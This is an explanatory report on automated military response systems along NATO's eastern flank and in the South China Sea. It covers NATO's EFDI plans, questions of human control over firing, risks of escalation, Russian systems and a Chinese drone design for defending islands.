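# Automated military response on NATO's eastern flank and in the South China Sea, and the risk of escalation

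## What automated response means and where it would be used

An automated response system links sensors, software and weapons to detect a threat and prepare or carry out a response with little human action. Navies have relied on narrow versions since the 1980s, mainly to protect single ships from incoming missiles. Cheap drones and sensors now monitor much of the front in Ukraine, and since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 military planners have begun to apply automated response to whole borders and groups of islands. NATO members are placing sensors, drones and weapons along the alliance's border with Russia and Belarus, partly under a land warfare concept called the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI). In the South China Sea, Chinese researchers have proposed an uncrewed defence for islands that several states claim, and the United States and the Philippines use uncrewed systems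 in the same waters.

Automated response systems are both attractive and dangerous because they are fast. A system that reacts in seconds may stop an attack that human staff would respond to too late. It may also fire at something harmless, or start an exchange of fire before any political leader has heard of the incident.

### A drone over Lithuania

On the night of 10–11 November 2026, a drone flew from Belarus across Lithuania, and crewed fighter jets responded. An automated system would have to take over the work involved in such a response, which armed forces call the kill chain. It consists of the steps from detecting a target to attacking it and checking the result.

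Belarusian officials gave the first warning at 22:47, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets track drone across Lithuania but cannot shoot it down* (2026). They reported unknown objects heading for Lithuania and said they were trying to stop them. The first objects Lithuanian radar picked up turned away towards Latvia and Russia. But one drone crossed the border near the southern town of Druskininkai, flew into Poland about five minutes later, then turned back and headed north through Lithuania.

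Identifying the drone was harder than detecting it. Radar gives an object's position and speed, but not who launched it or why. UNN's *The Baltic states declared an air raid alert over an unidentified drone* said its origin was unknown. It could have been Russian, or a Ukrainian drone on its way to a target in Russia. Several Ukrainian drones had strayed into Baltic and Finnish airspace in the preceding months, and Kyiv accuses Russia of deliberately diverting them with electronic warfare. The sky was also crowded. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) reported four drones and dozens of sightings of suspected balloons moving from Belarus towards the border that night.

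The decision and the attack came next. Jets tracked the drone and tried to bring it down near Biržai, in the north. Euronews reported two attempts. They failed, and the prime minister later said that searchers had found fragments of a jet's missile near the town. Vilmantas Vitkauskas, who heads Lithuania's National Crisis Management Centre, suggested poor weather or the risk of firing over the area as possible reasons. The second reason involves judging whether the missile might do more harm on the ground than the drone would.

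Such a missile is an effector, the general term for anything that acts on a target, including attack drones and jammers. About two weeks later, Latvia launched an interceptor drone, alongside NATO jets, at another intruder, according to Vesti.bg's *Латвия и Естония издадоха предупреждения за въздушна заплаха заради дронове* (2026).

The last step, assessment, meant recognising that the shots had missed and continuing to track the drone. UNN reported that Latvia and then Estonia tracked it.

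The morning after, public accounts still differed on when the drone had arrived. The defence minister put its entry at about 23:00. Daily Baltic's *Drones trigger two air alerts in Lithuania as Latvia, Estonia warned* (2026) implies that it arrived around 00:30, when a second alert followed almost immediately after the first. The difference affects any estimate of how long the defenders had to act.

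To automate this chain, somebody in Lithuania would have to decide beforehand what the system should do and when. Such a standing instruction, in software or in orders, is a response rule. A hypothetical rule would be to launch an interceptor if an object crosses the border at low altitude, sends no identification signal and heads for a town. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) distinguishes two ways to build the software behind a rule. Rule-based systems follow if/then instructions that people wrote. Machine learning systems find patterns in data, so programmers don't spell out how to tell a drone from a balloon on radar.

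The same rule can leave a person with very different amounts of control.

| Human role | What the person does | The November drone under this arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Must approve each attack | The software recommends an interceptor, which stays on its launcher until an officer approves |
| On the loop | Can stop an attack but need not approve it | The interceptor launches by itself, and an officer has until impact to call it off |
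| Out of the loop | Has no part in the attack | The interceptor launches and strikes, and officers learn of it afterwards |

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon covers more than the bottom row. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, including weapons that an operator can override. A weapon with a human on the loop therefore counts as autonomous. The Pentagon calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it attacks only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches this category roughly to a human in the loop.

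### Close-in defence, advice and target selection

Much public argument about "AI weapons" runs together three technologies with different histories and different risks.

The oldest form of automated response is close-in defence. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, entered service in 1980. It is automated because a missile skimming the sea leaves a crew too little time to aim. In the 2012 version of its directive on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense allowed supervised autonomous weapons to select targets, other than people, for the local defence of crewed bases and vehicles against urgent or mass attacks. These limits keep errors small because the weapon fires only at things already close to what it protects. Breaking Defense reported that, under the 2023 revision, supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles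 are also exempt from a senior review, provided that they target equipment and not personnel. An uncrewed vehicle can patrol far ahead of any soldier, so "local" defence can take place there too.

AI that advises commanders sorts sensor data, ranks possible targets or proposes courses of action, and a person decides what to do, including whether to fire. This is often safer than letting the system act on its own, but the person may stop checking its output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for errors, and Horowitz links it to periods when users believe a technology works better than it does. An officer who approves every recommendation within a second is formally in the loop but adds little to the decision. Advisory software is also hard to fit into official categories. According to Just Security, it is unclear where the Pentagon's definitions would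 place AI agents that plan and carry out several steps for a commander.

Weapons that choose their own targets have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and dives into them, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's technical definition. In 2025, Ukrainian intelligence called Russia's newer V2U attack drone autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and strike targets without a radio link to an operator. The evidence in such cases is often thin. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones hunting retreating forces in Libya, and some analysts concluded that the drones had operated autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

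An armed force can choose to use less autonomy than a weapon offers. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission with an operator only supervising, but according to Just Security, operators have reportedly kept the final decision to attack. A rival watching an Altius on radar cannot tell whether a human will make that decision. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Pentagon does not require a human in the loop, although it is often said to. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which US diplomats have described as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

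An automated response system can contain all three technologies, and how they are connected matters as much as what each one does. A sensor on one stretch of border may send data to advisory software at a headquarters, which passes a target to a drone elsewhere. Each part can comply with the rules for its own category even if the system as a whole leaves very little for a person to do.

### How a clash grows

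The RAND Corporation's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Thresholds exist in people's minds, so the two sides can disagree about whether anyone has crossed one. In 1995, for example, NATO planners used cruise missiles against a Bosnian Serb air-defence target for purely practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the use of a new weapon as a major escalation.

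RAND's study separates three mechanisms:

- Deliberate escalation is a knowing choice, as when Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to break Britain's economy.
- Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act whose author did not expect the other side to see it as escalation, as when United Nations forces advanced into North Korea in 1950 and brought China into the war.
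- Accidental escalation follows from an act that nobody in authority intended, as when German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain bombed Berlin the next night.

Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation call for different remedies. Threats can deter deliberate escalation but not inadvertent escalation, because the side that escalates inadvertently does not know that it faces a choice. It needs information about what its opponent fears. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, sound procedures and well-trained operators. *Dangerous Thresholds* also warns that these remedies can conflict, since measures meant to deter an enemy may make accidents more likely.

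Response rules are hard to classify under this scheme. If software misidentifies an airliner and launches an interceptor at it, the escalation is accidental because nobody intended that attack. If the rule works as designed but the neighbouring state interprets a volley of interceptors near its border as the start of an offensive, the escalation is inadvertent. Officials approved the rule on purpose, perhaps years earlier, without foreseeing that interpretation. The two cases could look identical on radar, and better sensors would help only with the first.

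*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history have begun without policymakers' authorisation. This claim is only about how wars start, and a clash can become much more dangerous before war breaks out. Leaders may also authorise a war in response to an event that nobody planned, such as a stray shot.

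Defence planners in both regions worry at least as much about a deliberate attack as about an unplanned one. A sudden strike begins with little warning and aims to succeed before the defender can organise a response. Its goal may be a fait accompli, a quick seizure that the other side must either accept or fight to reverse. In *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (Manea, 2026), Lt. Col. Sam Rosenberg, the US Army planner who led the development of EFDI, says he sees this pattern in Georgia in 2008, Crimea in 2014 and the opening of the 2022 invasion. Against NATO, he expects Russia to try to seize ground before the allies can agree on a response, then use nuclear threats to freeze the result. This is one planner's assessment, and it is also the argument for a concept he helped write.

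Rosenberg proposes deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. He thinks deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm after an attack, is too weak here because the war in Ukraine has shown how hard it is to retake lost ground. Denial has to work in the first hours, so its advocates want sensors and weapons already in place and connected.

Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first out of fear that the other will. Horowitz uses the broader term strategic stability for a condition in which two sides that both want to avoid war feel no pressure to strike pre-emptively, even in a crisis. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, but he thinks it applies more widely. A crisis can be unstable even when the defence is strong, for instance if the defender fears losing that defence to a first strike.

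### The two regions

On the eastern flank, Estonia and Latvia border mainland Russia, and Latvia, Lithuania and Poland border Belarus, Russia's closest ally. Finland added about 1,340 kilometres to NATO's border with Russia when it joined in 2023. Kaliningrad is a heavily armed Russian exclave on the Baltic Sea, between Poland and Lithuania. The strip of Polish and Lithuanian territory between Kaliningrad and Belarus is the Suwałki Gap, roughly 65 kilometres across at its narrowest. It carries the only land route from Poland to the Baltic states, so if an attacker closed it, NATO could reinforce them only by sea and air. The November drone entered Lithuania at the gap's eastern end.

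The South China Sea has no comparable line. China claims most of it. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected the historic rights that China asserts there, but did not decide who owns the islands. China does not accept the ruling. In the north, China has held all of the Paracel Islands since it drove out South Vietnamese forces in 1974, though Vietnam and Taiwan also claim them. Farther south, China, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia all keep outposts on the reefs and islets of the Spratly Islands, some within sight of a rival's. Brunei claims part of the surrounding waters. China has effectively controlled Scarborough Shoal, a ring of reef about 220 kilometres west of the Philippine island of Luzon, since a standoff with the Philippines in 2012. Taiwan also claims the shoal.

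This difference affects which conditions a response rule can use. On NATO's land border, both sides know where the line runs, so radar can establish that an object has crossed into Lithuania, even if its owner and purpose remain unclear. Around Scarborough Shoal, a Philippine patrol boat and a Chinese one can each regard the other as the intruder, so a rule that treats entry into a certain zone as hostile presupposes one side's disputed claim to the area.

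Civilian traffic also makes threats harder to identify in the South China Sea than on the Lithuanian border. Armoured vehicles rarely cross that border by mistake, and the civilians near it mostly live in known places. In the South China Sea, many merchant ships and fishing boats sail every day among coast guard ships and Chinese maritime militia enforcing rival claims. The militia's boats look like ordinary fishing vessels, so software may correctly classify a boat by its shape but still misidentify its crew's purpose.

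Treaties in both regions could also turn a local clash into a larger war. NATO treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, and the United States has a mutual defence treaty with the Philippines. The treaties, signed in 1949 and 1951, refer to forces, vessels and aircraft but do not mention uncrewed ones. If one side destroys a drone or an unattended sensor, governments will have to decide at the time whether that was an armed attack.

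## What NATO and Russia are automating on the eastern flank

EFDI is meant to stop a Russian attack before NATO's 32 governments have agreed how to respond. A member under attack can defend itself without waiting for a joint decision. But Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have small armies and little territory to give up, and most allied reinforcements would come from far away. Uncrewed systems at the border would have to hold off the attacker until they arrived.

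### The threat of a quick land grab

US Army planners describe the danger as Russian "mass and momentum". Rosenberg, in his interview with Manea, sees three parts to it. Russia can gather a large force quickly, as in 2022, when it assembled roughly 150,000 to 190,000 soldiers near Ukraine under the guise of exercises. NATO would take much longer to do the same, and may have few troops near the border when an attack begins. Russian air-defence and missile units could also keep reinforcements from reaching them. Rosenberg expects Russia to pose this threat within about two years of the end of fighting in Ukraine. His forecast depends on how quickly Russia can rebuild an army that, by his figure, is losing more than 1,000 soldiers a day.

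The defence news site C4ISRNET quotes Brigadier General Jamie Murray, deputy commander of the Estonian Division, who thinks the hardest case would be President Putin "nibbling a bit of any of our countries" and gambling that NATO would not react. A small seizure would be easier to defeat than a full invasion, but some allies might doubt that a few villages justified war with a nuclear power. With an automated defence, the first shots would depend less on that debate, and NATO forces might already be fighting when it began.

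The concept took shape within a few months. General Christopher Donahue took over US Army Europe and Africa in December 2024 and also led Allied Land Command, NATO's headquarters for land forces. In April 2025, his planners and other American commands simulated a Russian invasion in a war game. They first worked out how to disable Russian air defences and missiles with large numbers of cheap drones. In May, Donahue told them to combine this with a deep defensive zone of uncrewed systems along the border. EFDI has therefore had an offensive part from the start, and Rosenberg objects when people call it simply defensive.

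EFDI supplements NATO's regional defence plans, which still govern the multinational brigades near the border and the forces that would reinforce them. The uncrewed zone is meant to wear down an attacker until human troops can counter-attack with better odds. Rosenberg expects mostly Finnish, Polish, Baltic, German and Dutch units to run it, with the United States in a smaller role. He concedes that NATO as a whole still relies on American intelligence, satellites, long-range weapons and command systems.

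### Detection, disruption and destruction

Rosenberg divides the uncrewed zone into three layers. In the detection layer, cameras, heat sensors and microphones on the ground and long-endurance drones overhead would monitor for movement. An alert from one sensor would direct other sensors or weapons to the same spot, a process soldiers call "tipping and cueing".

In the disruption layer, cheap, expendable weapons would slow and break up the advancing force. They include one-way attack drones, drones that drop bombs, and "launched effects", which are small drones released from larger vehicles or aircraft. In the destruction layer, artillery, rockets, longer-range drones and missiles fired from shipping containers would then hit whatever was left. These heavier weapons are scarcer and more expensive, so the planners want to use the cheaper ones as much as possible.

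In January 2026, General Thomas Lowin, a German officer at Allied Land Command, described an "automated zone" to the German newspaper Welt am Sonntag. An enemy would have to cross it before reaching "a sort of hot zone" of traditional combat, according to AFP's *NATO wants 'automated' defences along borders with Russia* (2026). The Slovak news agency SITA, which relayed the same interview, reported that sensors would watch a strip several thousand kilometres long, inform all NATO countries in real time, and activate drones, ground robots and automated air and missile defences.

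Brigadier Chris Gent, who oversees new technology at Allied Land Command, told reporters in May 2026 that the depth of the zone was still being worked out in trials and would vary with the terrain. In parts of Ukraine, the area in which drones and artillery attack almost anything that moves extends 15 kilometres or more from the front.

It is also unclear which side of the border the zone would be on. Murray said Estonia does not want any Russian soldier on its territory, so its kill zone "could be conceivably on their side of the border". The zone's location would change what a response rule has to detect. If the zone is in Estonia, the rule can require that a vehicle has crossed the border, but if it is in Russia, the vehicle is still on Russian soil and somebody has to decide what distinguishes an invasion from an exercise. Murray was speaking about a situation in which deterrence had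 failed and war had already begun, but someone would still have to tell an automated system that this had happened.

### The network behind the layers

The layers are useful only if data moves between them, which is the purpose of a planned network that NATO officials call the EFDI data backbone. Each country would store its data in its own cloud, but could warn another country about a threat and let that country attack it. Gent says sensors are meant to "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries".

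*NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes the steps between detecting a drone and responding to it. In its example, a microphone picks up a drone inside a NATO country's airspace. Somebody first has to decide where the raw sound data goes. Software then turns the data into a track that another system can use, and the network passes the track to a neighbouring country if necessary. The last step is to launch a response in time. NATO wants to shorten this chain by having AI and autonomous systems handle more of it, and Gent confirmed that developers are integrating large language models.

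The backbone is easy to confuse with other software already in use. The best known, the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System, analyses large amounts of data to help commanders make decisions. NATO had bought it by July 2025, and NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* reported in 2026 that it had met all the technical requirements of NATO's operational command.

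*US-led artillery drill combines NATO nations' firepower for mass effect* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes ASCA, an encrypted system that connects different countries' artillery and passes live targeting data to troops abroad. More than a dozen NATO members have built it into their command systems, so allies can already share targets across borders. The backbone would add a chain that starts with an unattended sensor and can end with any suitable weapon, including a drone or a jammer.

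The backbone is at an earlier stage. An American team built a version in the first half of 2026. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that Finland, Lithuania, Italy and other countries connected to it at a "hackathon" in Germany in mid-June, the first time several allies had used it. UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank* reports a later conference talk by Major General Christopher Norrie, who became acting head of US Army Europe and Africa in July. He said that a four-day experiment in Romania had merged data from three manufacturers' radars into one national air picture without altering the radars. One of the radars, built to locate enemy artillery, also sent data to the backbone, where it could help defend against drones.

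Norrie also said that AI could generate thousands of options for attacking targets. Army staffs also use AI for more ordinary work. *Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line* (Blanco, 2026) describes an American artillery battalion that was trying to add a language model to its planning, partly to find gaps in its analysis of terrain and supplies. An error by the model could mislead a commander but would not launch a weapon.

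### The plan to disable Russian air defences

The offensive half of EFDI targets what NATO calls anti-access/area-denial complexes, which are groups of air-defence systems, missiles and radars that make it dangerous for an opponent to enter or move through an area. Rosenberg counts three main ones facing the eastern flank. Russian missiles in Kaliningrad, for instance, could threaten aircraft and ships bringing reinforcements to the Baltic states.

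Under the plan, ground sensors and long-endurance drones would find Russian launchers and radars. Many cheap attack drones and a smaller number of expensive missiles would then saturate the defences. Russian crews would have to use up interceptors on the drones or let them through.

When Donahue presented EFDI in July 2025, he said that NATO could now take down Kaliningrad's defences from the ground in an "unheard of" timeframe, and that his command had already planned this and developed the means (Defense News, *Army Europe chief unveils NATO eastern flank defense plan*, 2025). He offered no test results. A year later Rosenberg was more tentative, describing sensors that the army was still working to integrate and long-endurance drones it was "looking to" use. The plan exists, but there is no public evidence that it would work at the speed Donahue claimed. Kaliningrad also hosts missiles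 that can carry nuclear warheads, so a conventional strike there could have much wider consequences.

The two halves of EFDI would share sensors, data and possibly launchers. Donahue asked industry for a common launcher that could serve both attack and defence and fire any ally's munitions. He also wanted every system to be "optionally manned". A common launcher would be cheaper and more flexible, but Russian observers would struggle to tell whether a battery near the border was there to shoot down drones or to strike Kaliningrad.

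### Bunkers, ditches and interceptor drones

Much of the border's current defences come from national programmes older than EFDI. In January 2024 the three Baltic defence ministers agreed to build the Baltic Defence Line, a system of bunkers, anti-tank obstacles and stored barriers. Estonia planned about 600 bunkers. That May, Poland announced East Shield, a programme worth about 10 billion zlotys to fortify its borders with Kaliningrad and Belarus by 2028. According to Rosenberg, Poland is also deploying counter-drone systems under East Shield, and the Baltic states are placing sensors along their border.

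Obstacles make an automated defence easier to build. A ditch or a minefield slows vehicles and forces them onto fewer routes, which gives sensors more time to identify them and weapons more time to hit them. Murray argues that obstacles combined with EFDI would help offset Russia's larger numbers. Unlike sensors and weapons alone, obstacles also delay an attack without requiring anyone to make a rushed decision.

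MEROPS, an American interceptor drone system that Ukraine has used against Russian drones, is the part of the plan closest to everyday use. It destroys incoming drones with small drones, at far lower cost than conventional air-defence missiles. In October 2025, Defense News reported that American soldiers were training Polish and Romanian troops to use it and extending the programme to Denmark. Rosenberg said in July 2026 that several systems had been deployed in countries including Poland and Romania. The army also sent MEROPS to the Middle East to help protect US assets within days of the start of the American operation Epic Fury.

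Soldiers can learn to use counter-drone weapons quickly. Watkins (2026), in *U.S. Army air defenders in Europe talk the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative*, described a 20-day course near Lipa, Poland, in November 2025 for 20 Polish, Romanian and American students, most of whom had never worked with military drones. By the end, they had destroyed a jet-powered target drone. The army did not name the weapon, but described it as already proven in Ukraine, which fits MEROPS.

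A lack of money may delay the rest. Rosenberg thinks the main obstacle is that NATO's members cannot yet build enough systems at a low enough price or replace them fast enough. Members will have to pay much of the cost from their national budgets. Via Baltica (2026) reported in October that the European Commission had turned down a joint Baltic request for €500 million to develop an anti-drone defence system.

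### From the launch to the autumn 2026 trials

Donahue announced the plan, then called the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line, on 16 July 2025 at a conference in Wiesbaden, Germany. It focused first on the Baltic states. Trials began that September under Task Force X, a NATO programme in which soldiers test companies' equipment and put the best of it forward for purchase. In Lithuania, German troops used ground robots and counter-drone equipment in their operations. A trial in Finland in December focused on connecting systems. In May 2026, Latvia's mechanised brigade worked with ground robots during the Crystal Arrow exercise.

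Reporting on Lowin's January 2026 interview, SITA said that NATO wanted the system fully ready for deployment by the end of 2027 and that tests were already under way in Poland and Romania. That left less than two years to cover a border that TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* put at 3,500 kilometres.

The trials so far have been much smaller than this. *Wschodnia flanka pod lupą. NATO przyspiesza rozwój systemów antydronowych*, published by the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, described tests in Romania in spring 2026 that brought together about 500 soldiers and more than 200 systems, including radars, microphones, jammers and interceptors, in an area 2.5 kilometres long. A system that works there still has to handle forests, winter weather and jamming along the rest of the frontier, and it has to be maintained for years.

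Other trials tested individual links in the chain. *Digital Shield 2.0 strengthens allied air defense data integration in Estonia* (Watkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Estonia fired a surface-to-air interceptor under digital control for the first time, during an exercise in which allies also practised sharing air-surveillance data. In August, 650 people from 24 countries met in Latvia to connect sensors, jammers and command systems through SAPIENT, a common data language developed in Britain, according to Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems*. Engineers there said they could now run a complete counter-drone task through SAPIENT. In earlier trials it had linked more than 70 systems, some of which worked as soon as engineers plugged them in.

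These results make the technical side of EFDI look achievable, at least against drones, but they provide much less evidence about stopping an armoured invasion. The largest exercise of the autumn, Avenger Triad in October 2026, rehearsed a major land war with 4,000 people at command posts and more than two million computer-simulated troops, according to Eurasia Review's *Exercise Avenger Triad 26 Enhances Security Along NATO’s Eastern Flank* (2026).

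The most important test would be firing a weapon in one country using data from a sensor in another. Gent told Rozouvan on 12 May 2026 that NATO planned to hold the first such test by the end of the year, with at least two countries from central and eastern Europe passing data through the backbone. At Crystal Arrow, the Latvians had connected sensors and weapons only within their own forces.

There is no public confirmation that the cross-border test has taken place. The most likely occasion was FUSE, a set of NATO experiments in Latvia that ended on 30 October. According to IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting*, FUSE involved more than 30 countries and over 100 companies, and covered the digital backbone, counter-drone defence and AI-assisted targeting. Shephard Media's *NATO FUSE exercise plays out real-world scenario* reported that its scenarios included a drone swarm.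 Neither report describes a weapon in one country firing at a target found by another country's sensor.

Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs NATO's Military Committee, said during a visit to FUSE that he expected units on the eastern flank to have a multinational sensor-to-shooter chain against drone swarms "next year", according to The Brussels Times' *NATO eyes rapid tech integration as testing in Latvia targets drone threats*. If that happens in 2027, it will meet only part of Lowin's deadline, because a zone that can stop an army requires more than a chain that shoots down drones.

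The plan has also lost its main sponsor. Donahue left his American command in July 2026 after 18 months, and the army gave no reason (Sampson, 2026, *Gen. Christopher Donahue relinquishes command of US Army Europe and Africa*). General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, said at the farewell ceremony that allies had "bought in". The trials that followed in August and October suggest the work did not depend on Donahue alone.

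### Who decides to fire

NATO officials regularly promise that people will stay in control, though the promises cover different things. Lowin said that a human would always decide whether to use lethal weapons, according to SITA, but in the same interview he described sensors that activate defences. Both statements can be true if the automatic part is limited to jamming, moving drones into position or destroying uncrewed aircraft, none of which is meant to kill anyone. They can also both be true if a person approves every shot, and it is unclear from his reported words which he meant.

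Major Ben Schiff, who manages the backbone's development for the US Army, said in August 2026 that humans decide what a drone does but need not fly it, "because we don't have a million pilots". TechRadar reported that an operator would have the final say on each strike. However, one operator might supervise many drones and receive many requests at once.

IBTimes UK reported that NATO's AI-assisted targeting project would similarly retain human authority over decisions to engage and use AI only to sift data and suggest options. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which runs the project, wants to cut the time from information to decision by more than 50 per cent. Officers may have as long to think as before if software saves that time by moving data faster, but the commitment to human authority means less if they have to spend less time deliberating.

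Gent was more open about disagreement within the alliance, telling reporters in May 2026 that NATO countries give different levels of permission for autonomous sensors to fire effectors. He called this a hurdle. His remark suggests that NATO members do not yet all apply the rule Lowin stated to every kind of weapon. UNN's *"Deterring Russia": NATO creates a robotic zone on the borders with Russia* quoted Lowin as saying that each member must decide whether and how to take part.

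National differences matter most when the chain from sensor to interceptor crosses a border. Suppose a Lithuanian microphone detects a drone and the nearest interceptor is in Poland. If Lithuania allowed automatic launches against drones and Poland required an officer's approval, the network would need a way to determine which rule applied. If the country that fires applied its own rule, as seems natural, a Polish officer might have to decide within seconds whether to attack an object that could fall on a Lithuanian town, relying on a Lithuanian sensor whose reliability he could not check.

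Rosenberg lists "autonomy authorities", meaning who may allow a system to act by itself and under what conditions, among the gaps NATO still has to close. He considers this a solvable problem of engineering and policy. The engineering may well be solvable, but the policy requires up to 32 governments, with different laws and different distances from Russia, to agree on when a machine may fire, or at least to accept each other's rules.

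Public statements also don't specify who could switch the zone on. A rule for a battlefield without civilians would be dangerous in peacetime, when farmers, border guards and stray drones are in the area. Gent noted that Latvians already have to ask where a drone might land if they shoot it down. NATO would therefore need separate peacetime and wartime settings, and somebody with the authority to switch between them. If all the allies had to agree to the switch, the response would start with the delay that EFDI is supposed to overcome. A national commander who could make the switch alone could commit other countries' weapons.

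Human approval also depends on a working link between the person and the weapon, and Russia is skilled at jamming such links. El Español's *La OTAN pone a prueba la resiliencia de las comunicaciones militares* (2026) describes NATO's October trials in Latvia, which tested ways to switch between radio frequencies, satellites and other routes when one fails. If every route failed, a drone would have to return, wait or continue alone. If it continued, it would be acting without human approval when the battle was most confused.

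### What Russia has automated

Russia's automation is harder to assess because, while NATO officers discuss their plans at conferences, much of what outsiders know about Russian systems comes from manufacturers' advertising, battlefield videos and wreckage that Ukrainians have taken apart. The best-documented Russian systems are separate weapons and command networks, and none is comparable to EFDI's proposed zone along a whole border.

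Automation is most firmly established in air defence. The Pantsir, a vehicle that carries guns and short-range missiles, has been in Russian service since 2012 and protects air bases, industrial sites and Moscow. Its manufacturer advertises a fully automatic mode in which the vehicle detects, tracks and engages targets without its crew. The similar Tor missile system is also highly automated. Russia has fielded both in large numbers and used them in Ukraine. There is no public information on how often their crews use the automatic mode. Ukrainian drones have repeatedly got past such defences to hit refineries and airfields, so automation has not made these defences reliable against large attacks.

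Russia also has long experience of linking air-defence units. During the Cold War, Soviet engineers built automated command systems to combine radar data and divide targets among missile batteries, and Russian brigades use modern descendants such as Polyana-D4. These systems resemble part of NATO's backbone, but they connect one country's forces under one chain of command, so Russia does not have to reconcile 32 sets of national permissions.

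Claims about autonomy most often go beyond the evidence when they concern attack drones. Russia's most widely used long-range drone is the Geran-2, its version of the Iranian Shahed. The basic model flies automatically to coordinates entered before launch, but it is not an autonomous weapon because a person chooses the target.

The Lancet, a smaller attack drone, normally sends video to an operator, who picks a target. Since 2023, Russian footage has shown software on some Lancets marking a target as locked, and the manufacturer has advertised automatic recognition. A lock can keep a drone on course if jamming cuts the radio link in the last seconds. The footage does not show whether a person or the software chose the target.

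The physical evidence is better for the V2U, the newer drone that Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous. Ukrainian specialists who examined wreckage in 2025 reported a compact Nvidia computer capable of running image-recognition software on board. Such a computer makes autonomous target selection plausible, but it would also be useful for navigation without satellites, and its presence does not prove how the drone behaved in any particular attack. Ukraine also has an interest in publicising Russian use of Western components.

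Russia also avoids jamming without autonomy, by using large numbers of drones that pilots steer through a thin fibre-optic cable trailing behind each drone. Jammers cannot block the signal, and the pilots stay in control until impact.

Russia's record with ground robots is a reason not to take announcements at face value. After Russia tried the armed Uran-9 in Syria in 2018, Russian military researchers reported that its operators had repeatedly lost contact with it, twice for up to an hour and a half. In January 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former deputy prime minister, claimed that another robot, the Marker, would be able to recognise and attack Western tanks in Ukraine automatically, but no public evidence has confirmed that it did so.

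Russia also spent years developing a unified digital command system for its ground forces, but many units in Ukraine relied on commercial apps. When the authorities blocked the chat service Discord in October 2024, Russian military bloggers complained that troops had been using it to share live drone video. The defence ministry has since promoted a system called Svod, which is supposed to combine reconnaissance data and help commanders choose a response. Its stated purpose is similar to Maven's, but there is little independent evidence of how widely Russian units use it or how well it works.

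Russia's strongest advantage is practice, because its forces launch and face drones every day and can change their software and tactics in response. Colonel Tom Noble, deputy commander of the US Army's air-defence command in Europe, said at a Paris arms fair in June 2026 that adversaries were using current wars as a "live incubator". NATO has also learned from Ukrainian soldiers, but no exercise has shown how its own network would perform against an opponent trying to deceive and destroy it.

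## What China, the United States and the Philippines are automating in the South China Sea

No government has announced an automated defence zone like EFDI for the South China Sea. Many of the parts are already there, including radars, jammers, uncrewed boats and guns that can fire automatically, but they belong to rival states, and there is little public evidence that anyone has linked them. The most detailed public plan for linking them comes from Chinese researchers and has not been built.

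### The Chinese plan for defending islands

In July 2026 *Command Control & Simulation*, a Chinese journal of military technology, published a design for defending islands and reefs with drones, by authors at the China Coast Guard Academy and Dalian Maritime University. The Star's *Chinese coastguard proposes turning South China Sea isles into robotic fortress*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post report, overstated the plan's standing by crediting it to the coast guard as a whole. The paper is a research proposal; China has not deployed the system, and neither its coast guard nor its government has announced it as policy.

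The researchers started with the war in Ukraine, where cheap uncrewed boats such as the Magura V5 have attacked Russian warships in groups. They fear similar attacks on islands, where narrow passages leave little room for troops and create gaps in sensor coverage. They also consider the traditional kill chain too slow and fragile. Data passes through it one step at a time, so losing a single radar or command post can stop the whole process.

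Their alternative uses a model by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of the observations), deciding and acting. The Chinese design would spread these four tasks among many drones and fixed posts on the islands. If an attacker destroyed some of them, the others would keep working.

Aerial drones would sweep large areas of sky. Uncrewed boats would cover the low altitudes that those drones might miss, and underwater drones would monitor shallow channels and reef slopes. The system would merge their reports and rate each threat. Merging should help with objects that one kind of sensor detects poorly, such as a low boat that barely shows on radar but has a loud engine.

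Each drone would also carry an AI chip to analyse its surroundings, so that it could keep operating when communications were poor. This feature matters most for human control because jamming could cut the drones off from their operators, as on NATO's eastern flank. A drone that could only navigate and keep watch while cut off would pose little danger, but one that could also attack would be an autonomous weapon with a human out of the loop. The South China Morning Post's report does not mention a person approving attacks, with or without a working link.

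The design arranges its weapons in three rings around an island. In the outer ring, armed aerial drones and fast uncrewed boats would launch missiles or torpedoes. In the middle ring, uncrewed boats and aircraft would use electronic warfare to disrupt the enemy's decisions. In the inner ring, armed boats, one-way attack drones and underwater drones would destroy whatever got through.

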